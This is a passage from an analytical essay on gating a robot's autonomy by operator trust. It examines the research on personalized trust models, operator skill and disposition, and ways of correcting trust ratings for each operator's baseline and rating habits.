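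If people judge themselves and the machine accurately, this is a sensible way to divide up work. Say Jonas has his fifteen years of rescue experience and Maria is new. They drive the same robot, which can also drive itself, and these are the success rates:

| Terrain | Share of the work | Robot | Jonas by hand | Maria by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridors | 50% | 95% | 93% | 85% |
| Doorways | 30% | 85% | 95% | 75% |
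| Rubble | 20% | 60% | 90% | 50% |

Jonas should hand over only the corridors, which are half the work. He and the robot will then succeed 94% of the time, compared with 85% if he handed over everything. Maria should hand over everything, because her success rate would then be 85%, compared with 80% if she delegated only as much as Jonas. The best amount of autonomy is therefore twice as high for Maria as for Jonas, even though the robot is equally competent with both.

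An experiment by Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, relied on the same fact. Their 340 participants used a mouse to steer a cartoon penguin past obstacles, and could switch on an assistant that made the penguin more or less responsive. Making it less responsive might help someone who oversteers but hinder someone who already plays well.

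This is a strong case for treating operators differently, but it gives little support to a trust gate. If Jonas and Maria both know that the robot succeeds 85% of the time overall, both might rate their trust at 85, and the robot would have the same autonomy with each of them. The difference that matters is their own skill, which a trust rating doesn't measure.

### Self-confidence is also partly disposition

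A designer could add a self-confidence rating to the gate, but people misjudge their own skill. If Maria overestimates hers by 15 percentage points on every terrain, she thinks she drives better than the robot everywhere, does all the driving herself, and succeeds 75% of the time instead of 85%. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) suggest that overconfidence is one reason people with alarm systems often perform worse than the alarm system would alone.

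Self-confidence can also stay the same when the task changes. When Patton made the warehouse task harder, neither people's self-confidence nor their use of the automation changed.

Lee and Moray's own model has a place for disposition. As Williams, Yuh and Jain present it, the share of automatic control at time $t$ is

$$A_t = \phi A_{t-1} + a_1(T_t - C_t) + a_2 B + \epsilon_t,$$

where $T$ is trust, $C$ is self-confidence, $B$ is the operator's individual bias towards manual work, and $\epsilon$ is noise. $\phi$ sets how far past use carries over. If it is 0.8, a bias that takes two percentage points off automation use in each trial eventually takes off ten, because $2/(1-0.8) = 10$.

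In Lee's experiments, a model combining trust, self-confidence and these biases explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how people used three automatic controllers. The biases matched people's general attitudes to automation. So a gate that sets autonomy according to how much each operator would choose to delegate also partly reflects that operator's disposition.

Predicting use by subtracting self-confidence from trust may also be wrong. Williams, Yuh and Jain sort people into four states, with trust and self-confidence each high or low, and let each affect how the other changes. In their fitted model, confident people switch the assistant on 89% of the time if their trust is high and 10% if it is low. People with low self-confidence use it about half the time whether their trust is high or low. The model predicted use better than the subtraction rule did, scoring 0.72 against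 0.58 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

That comparison makes the model look better than it is, because the model has 152 parameters and they scored it on the same people they had fitted it to. The low-confidence result is also shaky, because they used differences in reliance to decide which of the model's states to call high trust, and the two low-confidence states barely differ in reliance. The participants' own ratings are easier to interpret. People who reported both high trust and high self-confidence used the assistant a lot, although the subtraction rule implies that their confidence should have made them use it less. Confident people may even be better at matching their trust to what automation can do, according to research cited in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*.

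In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) studied a personality trait called locus of control, which is how far people believe that their own actions determine what happens to them. Twenty people drove a simulated rescue robot that could also navigate by itself. For ten of them, only the human could switch between manual driving and autonomous navigation, and those who believed more strongly in their own control tended to trust the robot less (a correlation of −0.67). The other ten used a robot that could also switch modes itself, and in that group locus of control did not correlate significantly with trust.

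Locus of control was not significantly related to time spent in autonomous mode in either group, and that time averaged 80% and 77%. A real link could easily have been missed, because each group had only ten people and nobody felt strongly that outside events controlled their lives. But if the pattern holds, these operators rate their trust low and still delegate readily, which counts against using trust ratings to gate autonomy.

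Chiou and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which the robot continuously blended its own movements with the operator's. People with a strong sense of control sent the most commands and often came into conflict with the robot. Perhaps such people don't mind letting the robot drive for a while but dislike sharing control with it.

The best way to use skill as an input is to measure it. Saeidi and Wang (2015), in *Trust and self-confidence based autonomy allocation for robotic systems*, calculate both trust and self-confidence from what they call objective and unbiased measures. Their gate compares the weighted recent performance of the robot and the human. With equal weights and the overall success rates from the example, the robot is 8 points worse than Jonas and 10 points better than Maria, whatever either of them thinks. But the gate needs records of each operator working by hand,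 and there are few of these when the robot does most of the work.

### Which differences should count

The *Tele-Traversability* survey recommends matching a robot's explanations and its share of control to operators' experience, trust disposition and risk tolerance. It argues that a route is usable only if the robot can physically cross it and the operator finds it acceptable. The survey proposes this for future systems, and the case for adapting to some of these traits is stronger than for others.

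The survey also suggests a measure that could help to tell them apart: the relative gain in a performance score from using a personalized model instead of a general one. In the example with Jonas and Maria, the best single division of labour for both gives an average success rate of 87%. Fitting it to each person's skill raises this to 89.5%, a relative gain of about 3%. Personalizing for trust disposition would be justified on the same grounds only if it produced a gain of its own.

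Differences between operators can affect how well the human and robot do together, only how comfortable the operator is, or neither.

| Difference | What it affects | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at doing the task by hand | Joint performance | Change autonomy, task by task |
| Knowledge of the robot's weaknesses | Joint performance | Limit autonomy where the robot is weak |
| Tendency to cancel the robot's actions | Joint performance | Explain first, then give way if that fails |
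| Unease that doesn't change what the operator does | Comfort | Give more warning or explanation, or offer a choice |
| Habit of avoiding the top of a rating scale | Neither | Remove it from the estimate |
| Age or nationality, once skill and conduct are known | Neither | Ignore it |

Trust propensity can belong in more than one row. If Jonas's wariness makes him cancel the robot's actions, it affects joint performance, and a robot that ignores it will do worse. If he grumbles but lets the robot act, his wariness affects only his comfort. A designer has to watch whether he cancels the robot's actions to tell which case applies.

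Operators' comfort still matters. Two of Li and Zhang's students said that people should be able to override the robots manually or stop using them, even though they preferred the version that took their trust into account. If letting Jonas drive the corridors himself lowers the success rate there by two percentage points, his employer may reasonably let him. His unease is a much weaker reason to leave alone a gas leak that could kill everyone on the site.

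Risk tolerance is harder to classify, because it affects what counts as good performance. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) had 400 people decide whether to let a drone choose where to go. Their decisions depended on their overall trust in the drone, but also on how capable they thought it was and what they thought it was trying to do, including how much risk it would take. An operator can therefore think a robot is highly competent and still have good reason to limit its autonomy, because it takes risks that they wouldn't.

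Whether an operator's risk tolerance should count depends largely on who could be hurt. If the worst outcome is a scratched robot, the operator's preference can set the limit on risk, provided that the robot's owner agrees. If bystanders could be hurt, the limit should be the same for every operator. *Tele-Traversability* describes a mode that could enforce such a limit. In this mode, the robot checks each command against its sensor data and blocks the hazardous ones.

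## Fitting the trust model to each operator

Designers can personalize three parts of a trust gate. They can estimate each operator's trust from that operator's ratings and behaviour instead of a model of the average person. They can give each operator a different rule for turning trust into autonomy, such as a threshold of 50 for Jonas and 70 for Maria. Or they can choose each operator's starting autonomy from a questionnaire about personality or culture, before the operator has seen the robot do anything.

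Improving the trust estimate and lowering the threshold have different effects. If a company estimates Jonas's trust perfectly but keeps the threshold at 70, his trust score of 60 still closes the gate. Lowering his threshold to 50 opens the gate, even if the estimate is no better.

### Four numbers for each operator

The example of Operators A and B used a simple version of the model in Guo and Yang's *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. The full model describes each operator with four numbers. Two of them, $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$, are the imagined successes and failures that the operator starts with. The other two, $w^s$ and $w^f$, are the weights that the operator gives to each real success and failure. After $n_s$ successes and $n_f$ failures, trust follows a Beta distribution with parameters

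$$\alpha = \alpha_0 + n_s w^s, \qquad \beta = \beta_0 + n_f w^f,$$

and the predicted trust is the average of that distribution, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

An operator with $\alpha_0 = 30$, $\beta_0 = 20$, $w^s = 2$ and $w^f = 5$ starts with a trust of 30/50, or 0.60. If the robot succeeds at its first task, her trust rises to 32/52, or 0.62. If it fails, her trust falls to 30/55, or 0.55. If she had started with $\alpha_0 = 3$ and $\beta_0 = 2$, her trust would also have begun at 0.60, but a single failure would have cut it to 0.30.

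To find these numbers for a new operator, Guo and Yang start with people who have already worked with the robot and rated their trust after every task. They find the four numbers that make each person's ratings most likely. The distribution of these numbers across people becomes the population prior, which describes how common different values are. The new operator then does a short training session and rates her trust after each task. The model's estimate for her is the set of numbers that best fits both her ratings and the prior.

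Suppose the robot fails once and the operator's trust rating drops from 0.60 to 0.42. A failure weight of 5 predicts 0.55 and a weight of 25 predicts 0.40, so her rating fits the higher weight better. But if most earlier operators had weights near 5, one rating won't move the estimate to 25. It will get there if her ratings after later failures also fit that weight. Between ratings, the predicted trust changes only with the robot's successes and failures, and the four numbers stay fixed.

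Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who worked with four simulated surveillance drones. The drones were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable at flagging possible threats, and people rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The researchers treated each person in turn as the new operator and the other 38 as earlier ones. With ten training ratings and then one rating every ten trials, the typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the same data, Lee and Moray's model had an error of 0.101 and Xu and Dudek's had an error of 0.139.

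An error of about 7 points out of 100 is good for so few ratings, but it is less clear how much of that accuracy comes from personalization. Xu and Dudek's model normally also uses data on when people intervene, which Guo and Yang left out to give all three models the same inputs. They also didn't test their own model with the same four parameter values for everyone. Part of its advantage may come from its mathematical form, which, unlike that of the other two, lets trust stabilize as experience builds up.

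The operator's own ratings seem to help, and their timing matters. The error was 0.059 with a rating every second trial after training and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Extending the training session from 5 trials to 40 reduced the error only from 0.076 to 0.068. About 28 ratings spread over the whole task gave a lower error (0.064) than about 46 ratings collected mostly at the start (0.068). A designer who can collect only a limited number of ratings should therefore leave some for later in the task.

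Four of the 39 people reported almost no trust from beginning to end. An accurate estimate of their trust is close to zero, so a system that allowed autonomy only above a trust threshold would never allow it for them, however good the drones were.

Guo and Yang assume that the robot's ability stays constant and that people see at once whether it has succeeded. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) builds on a similar Beta model to estimate trust at shorter intervals, because trust can change during a task.

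### Sorting operators into groups

Fitting a trust model to one person requires a lot of data from that person. An alternative that requires less data from each operator is to sort operators into a few groups and fit one model to each group.

Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) tried this with driving automation in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*. Participants watched an online recording of a simulated car driving through ten intersections and braking late and hard at some of them. They pressed a key whenever they would have taken over, and rated their trust after each intersection. The analysis covered 138 people, all of whom had seen the car make a mistake early enough to show how their trust recovered.

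The researchers described each person's trust with twelve features, such as its starting level, how fast it fell after a mistake and how high it was during recovery. A clustering algorithm split people into a "confident" group of 102 and a "skeptical" group of 36. The skeptical group started with less trust and lost it faster. Separate models for the two groups predicted trust better than a single model for everyone. Grouping people this way improved predictions much more than grouping them by age, gender or driving style.

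| Grouping | Cut in squared error, regression model | Cut in squared error, Kalman filter model |
|---|---|---|
| Trust dynamics | 29.1% | 31.1% |
| Age | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| Gender | 7.1% | −0.3% |
| Driving style | 11.3% | −1.7% |

These numbers overstate how well grouping by trust dynamics works. Liu and colleagues formed these groups from everyone's ratings over the entire drive, and only then split people into those used to fit the models and those used to test them. Each test participant's group therefore already reflected the ratings the model had to predict, which was not true of the age groups.

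Grouping people by the same trust ratings a model is meant to predict can greatly reduce its error without helping it predict a new operator's trust. For example, if trust is normally distributed, splitting people into a more trusting half and a less trusting half and predicting each half's average gives a squared error 64% ($2/\pi$) lower than predicting the overall average for everyone. The effect on Liu and colleagues' results is probably smaller, because their general model already had other information to work with. It is unknown how much of the 29 to 31% would remain if people were grouped without using the ratings being predicted.

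They suggest that a small amount of data would be enough to place a new driver in a group, but they didn't test this. It may be harder than they suggest, because one of the features is how quickly trust falls after a mistake, and the car's first mistake came between the third and the sixth of the ten intersections. The system couldn't measure this feature for a new driver until a good part of the drive was over.

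Williams and colleagues, whose participants supervised simulated search robots, ran a cleaner test. Their model updates trust with

$$T_{k+1} = A\,T_k + B\,P_k + G,$$

where $P$ is the recent rate of finding survivors minus the average rate so far. $A$ is the share of trust that carries over to the next step, $B$ is the effect of performance and $G$ is a constant. The model is called switched linear because it has one set of coefficients for times when the search is going better than average and another for times when it is going worse.

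For the pessimistic group, $A$ was 0.988 in bad spells and 0.997 in good ones. Because $A$ applies at every step, this small difference adds up. These people's trust covers half the distance to the level where it would settle in about 57 steps in a bad spell and about 231 in a good one. The optimistic group's trust adjusts faster in good spells, taking about 24 steps to cover half the distance, compared with about 173 in bad spells.

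Williams and colleagues fitted individual, group and population models to each person's first full session and tested them on the second, so the groups didn't depend on the ratings that the models had to predict. They compared the models by the largest mean squared error for any participant. This error was higher for the population model than for the individual models and all three group models. The models for the pessimistic and optimistic groups also had lower errors than the individual models.

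The researchers' explanation is that the individual models fitted the first session too closely, and people's trust behaved somewhat differently in the second. This is plausible and a good reason to pool data from similar people. But comparing worst-case errors favours small groups. The optimistic group had only about four members, and the largest of four errors will usually be smaller than the largest of about fifty, even if the models are equally good. The comparison between individual and population models is fairer because both covered everyone, although one unusual person could have determined the result.

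### A threshold for each person

A personal trust estimate of 60 doesn't show whether 60 is high for that person. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) address this in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* by fitting a personal threshold along with the trust model. Sixteen people drove a self-steering car through a simulated city, turning the automation on and off as they liked. At junctions, they rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload. In the model, a driver uses the automation when trust is above that driver's trust threshold, perceived risk is below a risk threshold, or workload is above a workload threshold.

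Thresholds like these could distinguish between two versions of Jonas who both rate the robot at 60. The first never scores anything above 60 and is happy to hand over control once his trust reaches 50. The second uses the scale as Maria does but won't hand over control until his trust reaches 75. A gate with a personal threshold opens for the first Jonas and stays closed for the second.

So a personal threshold can correct for an operator's habit of giving low scores. Subtracting each operator's baseline is another way to attempt this. But a personal threshold preserves reluctance to delegate, because it is fitted to the point at which each person chooses to delegate. The car in this experiment never made a mistake, though the drivers didn't know that, and everyone drove the same route, so differences between their thresholds came from the drivers, not the car's competence.

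Jeevanandam and Jain propose using thresholds to protect people from the effects of their disposition to trust, rather than to reward trust with more autonomy. They imagine two drivers, one with trust of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3, and the other with trust of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4. If the car predicts that it will need help soon, they would have it warn the first driver earlier, since overly trusting drivers tend to be bad at taking back control.

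The model is not yet dependable enough for this. When Jeevanandam and Jain fitted it to each driver's whole trip, it had more than 80% accuracy in matching whether the automation was on or off for 13 of the 16 drivers. For the seven drivers it described best, they then refitted it to the first half of each trip and used it to predict the second half. Its accuracy exceeded 80% for four of them but was only 41% and 36% for two others, which is worse than chance.

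Some people also never produce the data the system needs for fitting. Two drivers never switched the automation on or off during the stretch that the researchers analysed. Someone who always uses the automation behaves the same way whether their threshold is just below their current trust or far below it.

### Starting levels set from traits

A robot starts with no ratings or behaviour from a new operator to go on. Goroza and colleagues, who designed the sorting game with Otto, propose using the operator's personal factors to set the automation's initial parameters, then adjusting those parameters to how much the operator relies on the automation.

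The planned study would recruit about 100 Americans and measure their faith in technology, their propensity to trust machines and people, and the cultural norms they perceive around them. These norms concern whether a person's worth rests on their own standards, on social harmony or on reputation. The study has no results yet. Its game wouldn't test starting levels based on traits, because every player begins with all of the work and Otto with none. But it would show how strongly the traits predict trust and delegation, which a designer would need to know before using them to choose a starting level.

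The questionnaire would have to predict trust fairly well to be of much use. Suppose that trust in a robot has a standard deviation of 15 points across operators and a correlation of 0.3 with propensity. The best guess of an operator's trust then moves by 4.5 points for each standard deviation of propensity. Using the questionnaire instead of starting everyone at the average would reduce the company's typical error from 15 points to 14.3.

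Traits may predict the pattern of a person's trust as well as its level. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, people whose trust stayed low were less extroverted and less agreeable than the rest. Chung and Yang (2024) looked for similar links by surveying 130 people on a much longer list of characteristics.

A trait-based start is more open than any other form of personalization to the objection that the gate measures the operator, because a questionnaire filled in beforehand contains no information about this robot. The harm depends on who can change the setting afterwards. Otto's players could correct a bad starting level within seconds. If the operator can't override the gate, a low start could keep the robot from ever showing what it can do, as happened to Operator B.

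### Accurate estimates pass on more of the disposition

Estimating operators' trust more accurately would not stop a gate from treating them unfairly, because a more accurate estimate reflects more of each operator's disposition.

Many estimators combine what they know about the individual with what is typical of the population. In the simplest case,

$$\hat{T} = wT + (1-w)\mu,$$

where $T$ is the operator's own trust, $\mu$ is the population average and $w$ is the weight on the individual. Say the average is 65 and a wary operator's trust is 40. An estimator that gives the individual 30% weight returns $0.3 \times 40 + 0.7 \times 65 = 57.5$. One that gives the individual 90% weight returns 42.5. The second estimate is much closer to the truth about the operator, and it gives the robot less autonomy. In the earlier example of a planned 30-degree turn, the robot would turn 17 degrees with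 the first estimate and 13 with the second.

The two weights could belong to one estimator at different times. Statisticians usually set the weight according to how much data they have:

$$w = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}.$$

Here $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of trust between people, $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of one person's ratings around their own average, and $n$ is the number of ratings. With $\sigma_p = 15$ and $\sigma_e = 23$, a single rating gets a weight of 30% and the average of 21 ratings gets 90%. If the wary operator's ratings average 40 throughout, a gate with a threshold of 50 is open at first and closes as the ratings come in, even though neither the robot nor the operator has changed.

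A second, more trusting operator has a trust of 90 and uses an identical robot. The crude estimator returns 72.5 and the accurate one returns 87.5. The gap between the two operators' estimates is 15 points with the crude estimator and 45 with the accurate one, so improving the estimate triples the difference in how much autonomy their robots are allowed.

This doesn't make crude estimators fair, because the weight $w$ applies to everything in $T$, including whatever the operator has learned from watching the robot. A crude estimator therefore reduces the influence of a broken robot as much as it reduces the influence of the operator's temperament. In the company with randomly paired people and robots, leniency had 2.25 times as much variance as reliability, and multiplying both variances by $w^2$ doesn't change that ratio.

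The contrast is sharper with Guo and Yang's model, because it also uses the robot's record. If the model uses the same four numbers for everyone, it gives the same estimate for all people who have watched the same record, whatever their temperament. Fitting the numbers to each person lets the estimate reflect disposition.

Suppose a robot has succeeded 40 times and failed 10 times. The average operator starts with 7 imagined successes and 3 imagined failures, and gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 2. The impersonal estimate is then 47/70, or 0.67. Jonas starts with 5 of each and gives each failure a weight of 4, so his personal estimate is 45/90, or 0.50. The personal estimate describes Jonas better, but the impersonal one is more useful for comparing his robot with Maria's.

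The difference in weights persists, as it did when Operator B counted failures twice. With a threshold of $\tau$, and with $\rho$ as the ratio of the failure weight to the success weight, the gate is open in the long run if the robot's reliability is above

$$\frac{\tau\rho}{1-\tau+\tau\rho}.$$

At a trust threshold of 0.7, the robot must be 70% reliable if the operator weighs successes and failures equally, 82% if failures count double, and 90% if they count four times as much. A perfectly fitted model will therefore hold the robot to different standards depending on the operator.

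Researchers usually score trust models by their error against the trust people report, so a model with no error would reproduce every rating, including those of someone who never goes above 60 on principle. This is the right measure for a model meant to describe people, but it doesn't show whether predicted trust matches the robot's competence. If a designer wants autonomy to follow competence, the model also needs checking against how often the robot succeeds.

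### What personalization achieves

A personal model is still useful because it is much better for detecting changes in an operator's trust. Suppose a fault develops and the wary operator's trust falls from 40 to 20. With 30% weight on the individual, the estimate drops by only 6 points, which could be mistaken for noise. With 90% weight, it drops by 18. Guo and Yang suggest that a home robot could respond to an unexpected fall by trying to regain its owner's trust. The fall could equally be a reason to inspect the robot.

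Personal models can also help determine when a robot should let its operator take over. If low trust makes Jonas likely to cancel the robot's action halfway through, the robot needs a good estimate of Jonas's own trust, including the part that comes from disposition. Liu and colleagues' group models scored 21.7% higher than the general model at predicting when people would want to take over, although this figure has the same flaw as their figures for trust.

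A designer can also use the fitted values to identify what kind of wariness an operator has. An operator who starts with low trust but weighs successes and failures equally mostly needs the chance to watch the robot work. For an operator who gives failures four times the weight of successes, more watching won't be enough, and explaining why the failures happened may help more.

Researchers have mostly not tested whether any of this improves the division of work. Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026), in *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, reviewed 101 models from papers published between 2013 and 2023. Some estimate people's trust in robots, and some estimate a robot's trust in people. They note that models of human trust seldom influence what a robot does, though researchers have recently begun to use them that way.

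*When To Seek Help* (2024) tested this in an experiment on when a robot should ask its supervisor for help. It treats trust as a hidden quantity that the robot infers from the supervisor's behaviour. Most participants were more likely to intervene when their trust was low, especially on complex tasks, and the robot could raise their trust by asking for help with those tasks. A policy that took trust into account outperformed the best policy that ignored it.

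This is good evidence that trust can be useful for dividing up work. It is less informative about personalization, because the researchers estimated the model's parameters from one experiment and used them to compute the policy for the next. The policy could respond to a supervisor's current trust without any information about how that supervisor's trust usually behaves.

*Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) compared a general policy with an adapted one. Participants shared several simultaneous tasks with an automated teammate in a NASA multitasking test and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The teammate's policy used physiological data. Fine-tuning the policy gave no further gain in trust over the standard learned version. The researchers see a conflict between personalization and predictability, since a teammate that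 keeps adjusting to a person can be harder for that person to anticipate. The study measured trust but didn't use it to control the automation, so the result is more relevant to personalized allocation in general than to trust gates.

A direct test would give everyone the same robot and compare a gate that uses a general trust estimate with one that uses a personal estimate. It would need to measure override rates and team performance, as well as the error in predicted trust. Personal estimates might well reduce overrides. On a shared robot, they should also widen the gap in autonomy between wary and trusting operators, and only the team results could show whether the benefits justified that wider gap.

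## Correcting trust scores for the operator's baseline

The more closely a trust estimate fits each operator, the more the operator's disposition affects the gate. Normalization is meant to remove this effect by transforming trust scores so that they no longer depend on the operator's baseline or habits with the rating scale.

For example, two new operators, A and B, might share a robot with a reliability of $R = 80$, with each operator's trust following the linear model $T = b + sR$ plus noise. A has a leniency of $b = 30$ and a sensitivity of $s = 0.6$, so A reports $30 + 0.6 \times 80 = 78$. B has $b = 5$ and $s = 0.7$ and reports 61. A gate with a threshold of 70 opens for A and stays closed for B. If trust is used as a proxy for the robot's competence, a good correction should give both operators the same result.

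Five corrections are available, and they do very different things to this pair.

| Correction | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 61 |
| Subtract the operator's baseline | −7 | +21 |
| Standardize within the operator | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Regress out a trait score | 72 | 67 |
| Calibrate and invert | 80 | 80 |
| Set a threshold for each operator | Gate opens | Gate opens |

### Subtracting the baseline

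The simplest correction subtracts the rating that the operator gave before any experience with the robot:

$$T' = T - T_0.$$

If A's baseline was 85 and B's was 40, A's corrected score is −7 and B's is +21. A's corrected score is lower than B's because A expected more at baseline.

A baseline contains the operator's leniency, but also a guess about how reliable the robot will be. If that guess is $R_0$, the baseline is $b + sR_0$, and

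$$T - T_0 = s(R - R_0).$$

The correction removes the operators' leniency, as intended, but the scores now depend on how reliable each operator guessed the robot would be. A expected a reliability of about 92 and B expected 50, so the corrected scores measure how much better the robot did than they expected.

Subtraction works much better if everyone starts with the same guess. If both operators had guessed 60, their baselines would have been 66 and 47, and their corrected scores 12 and 14. A company could bring new operators' guesses closer together by giving them all the same test results before asking for their baselines.

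### Standardizing within the operator

Another option is to compare each rating with the same operator's other ratings:

$$z = \frac{T - \bar{T}}{SD_T},$$

where $\bar{T}$ is the operator's average rating and $SD_T$ is the standard deviation of those ratings. Suppose A and B have both seen the robot at reliabilities of 60, 70 and 80. A's ratings were 66, 72 and 78, and B's were 47, 54 and 61. The latest rating gets a $z$ of 1.22 for both operators, because standardizing removes differences in sensitivity as well as leniency.

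Standardizing also removes the robot's absolute level. For someone who had seen reliabilities of 30, 40 and 50, the 50 would get a $z$ of 1.22 too. If B had instead seen the robot at 80, 85 and 90, the 80 would get −1.22. The same performance would then look very good with A and very bad with B, because B had seen better.

Standardizing works worst when the robot's reliability doesn't change. All the variation in an operator's ratings is then noise, and dividing by a small standard deviation makes that noise look important.

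Leniency is harmless when one operator is choosing between robots. *Trust-Based Control and Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, 2017) describes a system that picks the robot with the highest trust level to lead the others. If the trust levels came from one operator's ratings, that operator's leniency $b$ would add the same amount to every robot's score and leave the order unchanged.

### Regressing out trait scores

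A company could also predict how much of each rating comes from a trait, such as propensity, and take that part away. It first fits a line across many operators to find $\gamma$, the number of points by which trust rises for each point on the trait questionnaire. The corrected score is

$$T' = T - \gamma(X - \bar{X}),$$

where $X$ is the operator's trait score and $\bar{X}$ is the average. Say $\gamma$ is 6, the average propensity is 3.5 out of 5, and A and B score 4.5 and 2.5. A's trust falls from 78 to 72 and B's rises from 61 to 67. The gap shrinks from 17 points to 5, but a gate at 70 still opens only for A.

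This correction can remove only what the questionnaire measures. If propensity and trust correlate at 0.3, the correction removes 9% of the variance in trust. If managers give the best robots to the keenest operators, $\gamma$ will include some trust that the robots have earned, and the correction will remove that too.

The right value of $\gamma$ may also depend on how the robot shares control. In the experiment by Chiou and colleagues, locus of control was clearly linked to trust only when the robot couldn't switch modes itself. A correction fitted to that group might add error for people whose robot can switch modes.

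### Calibrating on tasks of known reliability

If a company knows an operator's $b$ and $s$, it can run the linear model backwards:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{T - b}{s}.$$

For A this gives $(78 - 30)/0.6 = 80$, and for B it gives $(61 - 5)/0.7 = 80$. This is the only one of the five that recovers the robot's reliability itself.

To find $b$ and $s$, the company needs ratings of a robot whose reliability it already knows. Suppose it sets up practice tasks at reliabilities of 50 and 90. A rates the robot at 60 and then 84, a rise of 24 points for a 40-point rise in reliability, so $s = 0.6$ and $b = 60 - 0.6 \times 50 = 30$. B's ratings of 40 and 68 give $s = 0.7$ and $b = 5$.

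Researchers already collect data of this kind, but they use it to judge whether people's trust is appropriate. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes an experiment in which Kaniarasu and co-workers compared people's trust ratings with the robot's current reliability, which was either high or low. Wang and Pynadath counted trust as appropriate when people's trust ratings and their compliance with the robot's recommendations both matched its reliability.

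A trust rating can match a robot's reliability at one level by coincidence. A's rating of 78 looks almost perfectly calibrated for a robot at 80, while B seems to undertrust the same robot. But A would give a robot at 20 a rating of 42, and overrates every robot below 75. A's rating is accurate here because the robot's reliability is close to 75, where A's errors cancel.

The weakness of inversion is that it also divides the noise by $s$. Five points of noise in a rating become an error of 8 points in the reliability estimate for A, 7 for B, and 50 for an operator with $s = 0.1$. The last operator's trust differs by only 10 points between a robot that always fails and one that always succeeds, so 5 points of noise cover half the range.

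Calibration is also unreliable for such a person. If each practice rating has noise with a standard deviation of 5, the estimate of $s$ from two ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.18. For the operator with a true sensitivity of 0.1, the estimate is negative 29% of the time, and in those cases the corrected score goes down when trust goes up.

A statistician would deal with this by pulling the estimate towards the average reliability of the fleet. If the robots' reliability has a standard deviation of $\sigma_R$ and the noise has one of $\sigma_e$, the best weight for the operator's inverted score is

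$$\frac{s^2\sigma_R^2}{s^2\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

With $\sigma_R = 10$ and $\sigma_e = 5$, A's score gets a weight of 59%. The insensitive operator's score gets 4%, so the gate would hardly use it.

Even a sensitive operator's trust may not rise linearly with the robot's reliability. If Jonas's ratings match reliability up to 60 but he never rates a robot higher, he gives 60 to both a robot at 65 and a robot at 95, and no formula can recover the difference from his ratings.

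### Setting a threshold for each operator

Instead of correcting the score, a company can move the threshold. If it wants the gate to open when the robot's reliability is at least $R^*$, the operator's threshold should be

$$\tau_i = b_i + s_i R^*.$$

With $R^* = 75$, A's threshold is 75 and B's is 57.5, so the gate opens for both. Using these thresholds is equivalent to inverting the scores, because $T \geq b + sR^*$ is the same condition as $(T - b)/s \geq R^*$ when $s$ is positive. These thresholds differ from those that Jeevanandam and Jain fitted, which marked the point where each driver chose to use the automation and so included any reluctance to delegate.

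When ratings have noise with a standard deviation of 5, a common threshold of 70 opens the gate for 95% of A's ratings and 4% of B's. With personal thresholds, the gate opens for 73% of A's ratings and 76% of B's. For the operator with $s = 0.1$, it opens for 54%, which is close to chance.

*How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) instead proposed one set of cut-offs for everyone. The researchers used the Human-Computer Trust Scale, a questionnaire with nine statements rated from 1 to 5. In two online studies, 938 people watched a video about facial recognition for policing or for payments, answered the questionnaire, and described their trust in words. The researchers used these descriptions to label average scores of up to 2.30 as undertrust and 3.61 or more as overtrust.

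The two studies gave similar cut-offs, so the scores matched people's own descriptions fairly consistently. But no participant used either system, and the labels don't depend on how well a system works. Someone who gives an excellent system 3.7 is labelled as overtrusting it. The researchers warn that the ranges need interpreting in context and that comparing scores from different assessments is problematic. The ranges are a reasonable prompt for a designer to look more closely, but a poor basis for gating a robot's autonomy.

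Any threshold also depends on the quality of the questionnaire. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, cite an estimate that a two-way split misclassifies about 10% of people when the questionnaire's internal consistency (McDonald's omega) is about 0.7, and less than 6% when it is above 0.8. They also note that many researchers write their own trust questionnaires, which makes comparison difficult. A company that changes its questionnaire would have to re-estimate every operator's $b$ and $s$.

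### When the same score means different things

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people with the same attitude get the same score whichever group they belong to. *A Meeting Report*, on a 2018 OECD conference, notes that formal tests very often reject invariance between countries in large international surveys.

*Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale* (Beltrão, Sousa and Lamas, 2025) tested whether a scale of trust in technology measures the same thing in different countries. The researchers surveyed 586 people in Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Estonia and Mongolia about facial recognition for policing. The scale covers four perceptions of a system: its competence, benevolence and risks, and the legal and technical protection around it. For each pair of countries, the researchers checked whether the answers combined into these four perceptions, and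 into overall trust, in the same way. They shuffled people between the two countries 1,000 times to see how large a difference chance would produce.

Only three of the ten pairs passed: Singapore with Brazil, Singapore with Estonia, and Mongolia with Malaysia. Even in these pairs, average scores differed on at least one measure, so the researchers advise comparing the scores but not pooling them.

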